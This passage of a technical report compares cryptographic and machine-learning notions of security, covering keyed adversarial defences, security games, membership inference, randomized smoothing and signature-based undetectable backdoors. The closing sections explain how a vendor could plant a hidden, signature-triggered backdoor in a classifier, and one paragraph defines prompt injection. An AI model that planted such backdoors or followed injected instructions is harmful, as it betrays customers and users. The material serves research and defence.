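A two-pixel image shows how the fixed weights can reveal the secret pixel order. Suppose the classifier calculates $3u - 2v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two pixels in the secret order, and answers "cat" if the result is positive. The training image (1, 0) is labelled "dog". It scores 3 in the original order and −2 in the reverse order, so if the classifier gets this image right, it must reverse the pixels. With thousands of pixels, the attacker can't check every order, but can still use training to find a substitute that works.

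The labelled images serve much like known plaintexts (this report's comparison). The attackers who broke NeuraCrypt likewise trained a copy of its secret network. Rusu and colleagues reduced the shuffling defence's accuracy from about 97 percent to zero, using changes of the same maximum size as in the original tests. They did not report attacking the inversion or encryption versions.

### A stronger transformation

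Rusu and colleagues also built their own keyed defence, LINAC. For each image, LINAC trains a small network to predict the colour of a pixel from its position. A secret 64-bit number determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. Training stops early, and the classifier receives the values from one of the small network's middle layers instead of the image. The attacker knows the classifier's weights and everything else except the secret number, but can't get outputs for chosen inputs.

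The classifier was 93 percent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When the researchers tried 100,000 wrong keys, the accuracy averaged about 30 percent and never exceeded 57 percent. Guessing among ten classes would give 10 percent, so a wrong key still preserves some useful information, whereas decrypting an AES message with a wrong key produces what looks like random data. (This comparison is added here.)

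The attack that had broken block shuffling reduced LINAC's accuracy to 35 percent, again with changes of up to 8/255. The substitute was 95 percent accurate on ordinary images, but many of the adversarial examples calculated with it failed against the real transformation. Rusu and colleagues did not claim that LINAC was secure. They ran these attacks themselves, so LINAC had not faced an outside test like the one they gave block shuffling. LINAC is also slow, because preparing each image takes as much computation as running a large classifier.

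### A detector with secret bits

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret to detect adversarial examples rather than to classify them correctly. The detector turns each pixel value into a whole number and replaces it with the nearest prime below or above, depending on a secret bit. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

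The detector then compares the image with reference images in two ways, by rounded pixels and by the classifier's internal values. It checks for a mismatch between the two, because an adversarial change usually moves the image far from its original neighbours in the internal values but has much less effect on its neighbours among the rounded images.

The detector correctly sorted more than 95 percent of images into clean and adversarial for 12 of 13 standard attacks, and 85.7 percent for the other, blurring. Kaul and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the architecture but not the secret bits, and tried to make the two comparisons agree. These attacks reduced accuracy to between 84 and 90 percent on three sets of small images. None of the works discussed here reports an attack on the detector by outsiders. The designers of block shuffling had also reported success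 against their own adaptive attacks.

The secret may matter less than its length suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with its own secret bit. But if the detector scales values to four digits, as in one of the paper's examples, neighbouring primes are never more than 36 apart. The secret bit then changes a value by at most 0.0036, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image. An attacker who ignores the bits can therefore calculate the rounded image almost exactly. The paper's proofs don't establish how much the secret matters, because they rely on assumptions about how the classifier's internal values respond to small changes.

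The keys of most of these defences are also hard to replace. Changing an AES key takes almost no time, but a classifier trained with one secret transformation works poorly with another. AprilPyone and Kiya say the owner can replace the key by retraining the model.

### How much secrecy helps

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require defenders to publish everything. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it functions. They object to using secrecy as the main protection. Secrecy doesn't remove flaws, and it gives outsiders fewer chances to find them before an attacker does. Publication also helps other designers avoid the same mistakes. Hall and colleagues note, however, that open code improves security only if people look for flaws in it and developers fix them.

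Security researchers handle dangerous details through a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer about a flaw privately and publish it after allowing time for a repair. The researchers who extracted the final layers of commercial language models followed much the same process with OpenAI and Google.

Keeping a defence secret can be worthwhile even if it guarantees nothing, because it can delay attackers and make them do more work. A spammer who has to spend a week working out how a filter operates may choose an easier target. This fits Diffie and Hellman's advice to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. But breaking a good cipher takes an enormous amount of computation, and adding a few bits to the key multiplies that amount. Hiding a design usually adds work only once, because the attacker can reuse what they learn. Athalye and colleagues also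 point out that a defence is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

Fenaux and colleagues make a more specific case for secrecy. Attackers did better when their surrogate model matched the target, so they benefit from knowing whether the target is defended. The researchers analysed this as a game, comparing an owner who reveals whether the target is defended with one who doesn't. The invented figures below show the target's accuracy under attack.

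| | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended target | 40% | 80% |
| Defended target | 80% | 70% |

An owner who announces the choice should use the defended model. The attacker will then use a defended surrogate, and the accuracy will be 70 percent. Suppose the owner instead chooses at random and in secret, using the undefended model one time in five. If the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, the average accuracy is

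$$0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 80 = 72 \text{ percent}.$$

It is also 72 percent if the attacker uses a defended surrogate, so secrecy gains the owner two points.

This gain is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. The owner can publish both models' designs and even the one-in-five odds, and still average 72 percent, as long as the attacker doesn't know which model is in use. In this report's interpretation, the choice of model works like a one-bit key. The key would be very weak if the attacker could send test images, since a few adversarial examples of each kind might reveal it. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker has no such access, and argue that services can largely prevent query attacks by limiting the number of queries.

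## What counts as a break: attack probabilities, games and proofs

In the last example of the previous section, keeping the choice of model secret raised accuracy under attack from 70 to 72 percent. The attacker would still succeed 28 times in 100, which no cryptographer would accept from a cipher. Cryptography and machine learning set very different standards for calling a system secure or broken, and only cryptography has settled definitions of both.

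### Attack probabilities

In *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, David Evans (2017) listed the chance that an attacker succeeds by random guessing as $2^{-128}$ in cryptography, $2^{-32}$ in system security (the protection of ordinary software and networks), and $2^{-11}$ or $2^{-6}$ in adversarial machine learning. He described proofs of security as required in cryptography, common in system security, and "rare!" in adversarial machine learning.

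Nicholas Carlini, crediting Evans, used different figures for machine learning in a talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. He also gave the point at which each field considers a system broken:

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| System security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
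| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ |

In the first and last rows, the break doubles the attacker's chance of success. The cipher would still be safe to use, because an attacker making a trillion guesses a second, each with a $2^{-127}$ chance of success, would need about five billion billion years on average. Cryptographers call it broken because it is weaker than a cipher with its key length should be, and because attacks tend to improve. Against the machine learning defence, the attacker's chance starts at one half, so after one doubling the attack always succeeds.

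Small probabilities matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. If $p$ is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks will probably fail against such an attacker. If $p$ is $2^{-32}$, the chance is about 2 in 100 million.

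Attempts against a classifier are often not independent, since many classifiers always give the same answer to the same picture. But an attacker who can choose which pictures to attack may do better than the formula suggests. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, described an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The attacker had 1,000 pictures and wanted adversarial versions of any ten. This took about 24,000 queries when the attacker tried the pictures in random order, but about 20 when the attacker started with those that seemed easiest, judging by the attacker's own models. A success rate averaged over all pictures is therefore a poor measure of the threat from an attacker who needs only a few successes.

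The figures in Carlini's table don't all measure the same thing. The figure for ciphers is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try, while the figure for machine learning is better understood as the share of inputs on which a typical defence fails. Adversarially trained models, for example, keep about 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack. The table is most useful for comparing what researchers in each field are willing to publish as secure.

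### Before Shannon or in the 1990s

In the same talk, Carlini asked whether research on adversarial examples was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He answered "Maybe not" and concluded, "We are crypto pre-Shannon." One reason was the attack probabilities. For the other, he showed a picture and two altered versions at the same numerical distance from it, apparently to show that distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look.

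In the 1940s, Claude Shannon gave a mathematical definition of perfect secrecy and proved that the one-time pad satisfies it. Before then, designers could say only that nobody had yet broken their ciphers. Cryptographers in the 1990s still broke many new ciphers, but they largely agreed on what a break was. In 2019, Evans asked whether machine learning could ever have threat models as precise as those in cryptography, and then repeated Carlini's verdict.

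Carlini made the comparison again in a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, and added that models also fail when their inputs change for natural reasons. He reported that he and his colleagues tested 13 defences from major conferences between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them, reducing accuracy to roughly zero. They rarely needed new ideas, and a reviewer complained that their paper broke the defences with existing techniques. Carlini concluded that the problem was how researchers tested their defences.

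The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was more optimistic in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), an essay on his site, Schneier on Security. Machine learning security reminded him of cryptanalysis in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and new defences were soon broken. Cryptography eventually stabilised, and he expected machine learning security to do the same.

His main warning was that most attackers would not need this research. Someone who wants a system to mistake a gun for a turtle could design an object that fools it, but breaking into the computer and swapping the two labels is far easier. Likewise, a thief who could extract a model through queries can more easily steal the file that contains it. Attackers usually bypass encryption in the same way, through the software, hardware and people around it.

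Schneier still saw reasons to study the mathematical attacks. Someone who breaks a cipher can collect messages passively and decrypt them in bulk, whereas a hacker has to attack computers one at a time. He placed attacks on models between the two. The attacker uses the system's normal inputs, which is safer than breaking in, and the attacks may be easier to repeat on a large scale. He acknowledged that machine learning was far less mathematically sound than cryptography.

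Carlini and Schneier disagree less than their choice of decade suggests, because Carlini asked whether the field can define security, while Schneier described the pace of attack and defence and predicted what criminals would do. Language models have since weakened that prediction. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads the text follows them. The attack needs no conventional software flaw. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) notes that a widely used list of threats to language-model applications ranks it first, because it does serious damage and is easy to reproduce.

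### A game for ciphers and a game for classifiers

After Shannon, cryptographers began to define security against attackers with limited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali did so in the 1980s with semantic security, under which seeing a ciphertext gives an attacker no useful advantage in learning about the message. One standard version is a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the system and decides who has won. The table compares this game with a similar one for adversarial examples. This report adds the comparison, but Evans had already described the search for adversarial examples as a game.

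| | Chosen-plaintext game | Robustness game |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The challenger draws a key $k$ and a secret bit $b$, which is 0 or 1 | The challenger trains a classifier $f$ and draws an input $x$ with true label $y$ |
| Access | The attacker sends pairs of messages $(m_0, m_1)$ of equal length and receives the encryption of $m_b$ each time | The attacker receives $x$, $y$ and either the weights or answers to queries |
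| Final move | The attacker guesses $b$ | The attacker submits an altered input $x'$ |
| The attacker wins if | The guess is right | $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r$ and $f(x') \ne y$ |
| Result without an attack | 1/2 | The classifier's ordinary error rate |

The game for ciphers rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker can send the pair (0, 0) and then the pair (0, 1). The two ciphertexts match when $b$ is 0 and differ when $b$ is 1, so the attacker always wins. AES fails this test if a user encrypts each block separately. Practical schemes therefore add a fresh value to each message, so that two encryptions of the same text look unrelated.

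An attacker can win half of these games by guessing, so cryptographers measure the advantage, the difference between the attacker's success rate and 1/2. In the robustness game, the baseline depends on the model. A classifier that is wrong on 5 percent of ordinary inputs loses 5 percent of games even if the attacker changes nothing. Villa and colleagues therefore subtract the error rate without an attacker:

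$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of a valid answer in the absence of an attack. With $p$ at 0.95, an attacker who wins 53 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.48.

The value of $p$ is hard to establish because Villa and colleagues require it to hold for every efficient way of choosing inputs without access to the model, including methods that favour difficult inputs. An accuracy of 95 percent on a test set shows only how the model performs on inputs like those in the set.

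### What a small change leaves out

The limit $r$ on the size of the change stands in for the requirement that the altered picture still mean the same thing. In a talk, Athalye and colleagues gave two definitions of an adversarial example. The first is an input made specifically to fool a network. They called this definition correct but hard to formalise. The second is a misclassified input within a fixed distance of a given input. They described this definition as easy to formalise but incomplete.

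The distance limit can exclude changes that preserve what a picture shows and allow changes that alter it. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values without changing what it shows, while a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. Evans objected in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018) that the limit restricts attackers in an unnatural way and treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued more broadly in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any particular security problem.

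It is also hard to define a wrong answer. One option is to call an answer wrong if a small change to the input altered it. But any classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries between labels, so even a perfect one would fail near them. The alternative is to compare the answer with the true label of the altered input. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial examples, but the challenger would need such a classifier to check the answers, as Evans pointed out in his 2019 lecture.

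For malware, a computer can check whether an altered file still has the same effect. Evans and his colleagues started with 500 malicious PDF files and randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of them. They opened each new version in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine to check whether it was still harmful, and kept the most promising versions for further changes. Because they tested for harm directly, they didn't need to limit how much a file could change. One insertion was enough to get 162 of the 500 files past a detector called Hidost, and after 614 rounds of changes, Hidost accepted a working version of every file.

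They then retrained Hidost on the files that had fooled it. After two rounds, it wrongly flagged 85 percent of one collection of harmless files and 53 percent of another. A robustness game therefore also has to count errors on ordinary inputs, or a detector that blocks everything would win. The chosen-plaintext game avoids this problem because a separate rule requires decryption to return the original message.

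Ciphers also have a key length, which a designer can increase. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key multiplies the number of keys by $2^{128}$ but adds only four rounds. In theoretical work, cryptographers call an advantage negligible if, as the key length $n$ grows, it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power. A larger network or more training may make a trained classifier more robust, but nobody knows of a change that doubles the attacker's work each time the owner repeats it.

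### Membership inference as a game

Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data, avoids most of these problems. The challenger trains a model and flips a coin. On heads, the challenger gives the attacker a record from the training data, and on tails a new record from the same source. The attacker, who also has access to the model, guesses which kind of record it is. As in the chosen-plaintext game, the secret is one random bit, so random guessing succeeds half the time. The challenger always knows who has won because it can compare the guess with the coin flip, and nobody has to judge what a picture means.

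Suppose the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is below some threshold, and this happens for 70 percent of members and 40 percent of other records. The attacker is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 0.65,$$

so the advantage is 0.15.

An average like this can hide serious harm to a few people. If an attacker can identify 1 percent of the records with certainty and has to guess on the rest, the overall success rate is only 50.5 percent. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) therefore defines several versions of the game. One averages over models and records. Another fixes the model, which suits an audit of a model that a company has already released. A third fixes the record, so the attacker's advantage would be high for the record of an unusually exposed patient.

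*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2022) extends this approach to five privacy risks. Besides membership inference, it describes games for inferring a hidden attribute of a record, inferring a property of the whole dataset, reconstructing training data, and telling apart two datasets that differ in one record. It also proves relations between these games, so researchers can use a defence against one attack to draw conclusions about another, as cryptographers often do.

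The last of the five games is closely tied to differential privacy. For a setting $\varepsilon$, adding or replacing one record can change the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. In the membership game, the odds start at 1 to 1, so after seeing the model they are at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1. The attacker is therefore right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

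This is 73 percent for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 52.5 percent for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. $\varepsilon$ is probably the machine learning setting most like a key length (a comparison added here), because lowering it provably reduces the attacker's advantage. But a longer key requires only a little more computation, whereas a lower $\varepsilon$ requires more noise in training and usually makes the model less accurate.

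### A game for language-model systems

Villa and colleagues tried to write one game for classifiers, chatbots and agents (models that can take actions such as sending email). They describe each system as two procedures, learning and inference. Learning turns data into a model, and inference takes a prompt and a context and returns a result. The context holds material such as the developer's instructions or a web page the system has retrieved.

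A list of permissions specifies whether the attacker can see the model, alter the training data, alter the context or send queries. White-box evasion, poisoning, prompt injection and black-box attacks are then the same game with different permissions, although the attack models for ciphers did not include poisoning.

The attacker wins by making the system return a result that is invalid under a rule $\phi$, which covers whether the result is correct, useful and harmless. Trivial wins don't count, such as when an attacker who controls all the training data trains a model to say that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can.

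Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement $\phi$ as a program, and that different users, companies and governments might want different versions of it. Their game therefore makes clear what a claim of security would mean, but researchers can't run it to measure a chatbot's security. They would have to replace $\phi$ with something they can compute, such as a list of forbidden phrases or another model's classification, and an attacker might be able to fool the replacement.

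They used the framework to study a common design in which one model proposes an answer and another accepts or rejects it. Suppose the first gives valid answers with probability $p_1$ and the second judges them correctly with probability $p_2$. The whole system then works with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1,$$

because it can fail only if one of its parts does. With 0.95 and 0.97, the result is at least 0.92. They proved a similar bound when there is an attacker, so the combination is secure if both parts are. The theorem doesn't help anyone build a secure part, and they expect the second model to be about as complex as the first.

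### Confidential training data

Their main negative result is that strict confidentiality of training data conflicts with learning. The result uses the game with two datasets that differ in one example. The attacker chooses $n - 1$ training examples and two candidates for the last one. The challenger secretly picks a candidate, trains a model from scratch and gives it to the attacker, who guesses which candidate was used.

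Suppose the model learns to tell cats from dogs and is right about new pictures with probability $p$. If someone swapped all $n$ training labels, the model would learn to call cats dogs, and by the original labels it would be right with probability only $1 - p$. Now imagine swapping the labels one at a time. Each step changes a single training example. If no attacker has an advantage above $a$ in the game, each step can change the model's chance of giving the original answer by at most $2a$. The $n$ steps together change it from $p$ to $1 - p$, so

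$$p - (1 - p) \le 2na, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p \le \tfrac{1}{2} + na.$$

If $a$ is negligible in the cryptographic sense, the classifier is barely better than a coin flip.

The proof assumes that the learning algorithm works equally well regardless of which name is paired with which animal. This is reasonable for a classifier trained from scratch, but a language model that has already been trained on text about cats might learn the swapped labels less well. The game also treats every training example as confidential, including the fact that a picture of a cat shows a cat.

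The result restricts learning much less when the privacy guarantee is weaker. With 1,000 training pictures, the bound allows 95 percent accuracy as long as $a$ is at least 0.00045, meaning that some attacker may guess correctly 50.045 percent of the time. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ permits an advantage of about 0.025, at which point the bound no longer limits accuracy. So the theorem rules out useful learning with the secrecy cryptographers expect of a cipher, but not with modest privacy.

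Villa and colleagues suggest protecting only confidential information. An owner could remove it before training, handle it separately during training, or add a requirement to $\phi$ that results not reveal it. All three options require someone to identify the confidential information, which Villa and colleagues note is another classification problem.

### Proving that small changes have no effect

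Despite the trouble with definitions, researchers can prove some things about robustness once they accept a limit on the size of a change. The two-neuron network from the section on recovering weights gives a simple example:

$$f(a, b) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 4b + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3) + 5.$$

At the input (1, 0) the output is 14, which the service in the later example would report as medium (8 to 17). Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. The first neuron's value before the ReLU then stays between 2.4 and 3.6, so the neuron is always active. The second neuron's stays between −2.2 and −1.8, so it is always inactive. The output therefore lies between 12.2 and 15.8, and no allowed change can alter the label.

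If a neuron might switch within the allowed range, the proof has to cover both cases, and with $n$ such neurons there may be $2^n$ combinations. Evans's 2019 lecture describes how to give this problem to optimisation software. For a neuron whose value $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the output $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ satisfies

$$h \ge z, \quad h \ge 0, \quad h \le z - l(1 - s), \quad h \le us,$$

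where $s$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. The software looks for an allowed input that changes the label. If it can show that none exists, the classifier is certainly robust at that point. The general problem is NP-complete, but good software can often rule out many combinations at once. In 2017, Evans listed the gap between formal methods, which worked on small models, and experimental ones, which worked on complex models, as an open problem.

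Randomized smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. Carlini lists it among the few ideas that had not failed, citing *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen and colleagues. The owner adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. If the most common answer has probability $p$ of more than 1/2, no change shorter than

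$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$.

For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network answers "cat" for 90 percent of the noisy copies, the radius is $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, or about $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. If a flat boundary separates "cat" from everything else and 90 percent of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the original picture must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary. An attacker who moves the picture straight towards the boundary has to cover this distance before "cat" loses its majority. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a shorter change.

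A radius of 0.64 is fairly small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so a change of this length, spread evenly, would alter each value by about 3/255. The usual test allows changes of up to 8/255 per value, which can add up to a length of about 1.74. To cover that radius with the same noise, the network would have to classify about 99.98 percent of the copies as "cat". More noise would increase the radius for a given $p$, but it would also make the picture harder to recognise.

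The guarantee doesn't cover rotations, stickers or other changes that exceed the radius. Within the radius, the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. In practice the owner has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, which takes more computation for every answer and leaves a small chance that the stated radius is too large.

### Robustness based on hard problems

Smoothing protects against any perturbation within the radius, however much computing power the attacker has. Ciphers such as AES give a weaker guarantee, because an attacker with unlimited time could find the key. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2020), Garg and colleagues asked whether a classifier could have this weaker kind of security, which holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

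Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to construct learning tasks in which a classifier can resist efficient attackers but not attackers with unlimited computing power. In a simplified version, every genuine input comes with a signature that only the data's source can produce and that the classifier can check. An attacker who changes the input needs a new valid signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find one, but an efficient attacker could not without breaking the signature scheme. Garg and colleagues also proved that any task with such a gap depends on some hard computational problem.

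These tasks are artificial, because the signatures are part of the data. Ordinary photographs don't come with signatures, and even if cameras added them, a photograph of a road sign with misleading stickers on it would still get a valid signature. The result shows that hardness can produce robustness in principle, but not how to make an existing image classifier robust.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, replaced the limit on distance with a test of whether an attack looks natural. An attacker sends a batch of inputs, and a defender answers them and may flag some as suspicious. A transferable attack makes every defender with limited resources give many wrong answers, while the defender flags the inputs about as often as natural ones. In a defence, the defender publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs,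 but keeps some random bits private, like a cipher's key. Any attacker with limited resources then either causes few errors or changes how often the rule flags inputs.

They proved that every classification task learnable with limited resources has one or the other, if the successful side may use roughly the square of its opponents' resources. For instance, an attacker might need about a trillion operations to beat every defender limited to a million. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for a given task.

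The guarantees are also weak by cryptographic standards. With one choice of settings, the attack causes errors on at least 10 percent of inputs and changes the flag rate by at most one percentage point. The corresponding defence limits errors to 25 percent unless the attack changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points, a change that could take very many inputs to detect.

The theorem doesn't extend to every task with many valid answers, such as writing text. Gluch and colleagues used several advanced cryptographic tools, including a form of homomorphic encryption, to construct a task that is an exception. When the gap in resources is slightly smaller, this task has neither a transferable attack nor a defence that publishes a fixed model, but a defender can still succeed by doing extra computation after seeing the input. Like the tasks of Garg and colleagues, it was built to settle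 a question of principle, and its security depends on assumptions about the cryptographic tools.

Cryptographers have also studied indistinguishability obfuscation, which aims to hide a program's workings from the person who runs it. In principle, it could let someone run a model on their own computer while learning little more than they would from queries. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview, Carlini said the technique was nowhere near practical for machine learning models. Even if it worked, an attacker could still query the model.

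### Backdoors protected by digital signatures

Cryptography can also help an attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how a dishonest company could train a classifier for a customer and keep a secret way to control its answers.

One of their methods works with any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the company wants; otherwise it answers normally. The company keeps the signing key, so only it can activate the backdoor. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the company could hide a signature in the lowest bit of 512 of them, changing each by at most 1/255.

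A customer who can only send queries has almost no chance of discovering this. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, the customer would have to forge a signature. The two classifiers therefore have practically the same accuracy on any test set, and standard attacks find no more adversarial examples for the altered one than for the original. Yet the altered classifier has an adversarial example a tiny distance from almost every picture. Angluin and Kharitonov used signatures similarly in 1991, to make a learner's queries useless.

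This method depends on the signature scheme being secure and on the customer not having white-box access to the classifier, which might reveal the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also devised backdoors that stay hidden from a customer who has the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with random features, and under further assumptions that certain problems are computationally hard.

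The result means that a customer can't rule out such a backdoor by testing the network, no matter how many inputs they try. The guarantee from randomized smoothing still holds, because it doesn't depend on who trained the network. A customer who adds fresh noise to every input will almost certainly destroy the hidden signature before the network can check it.
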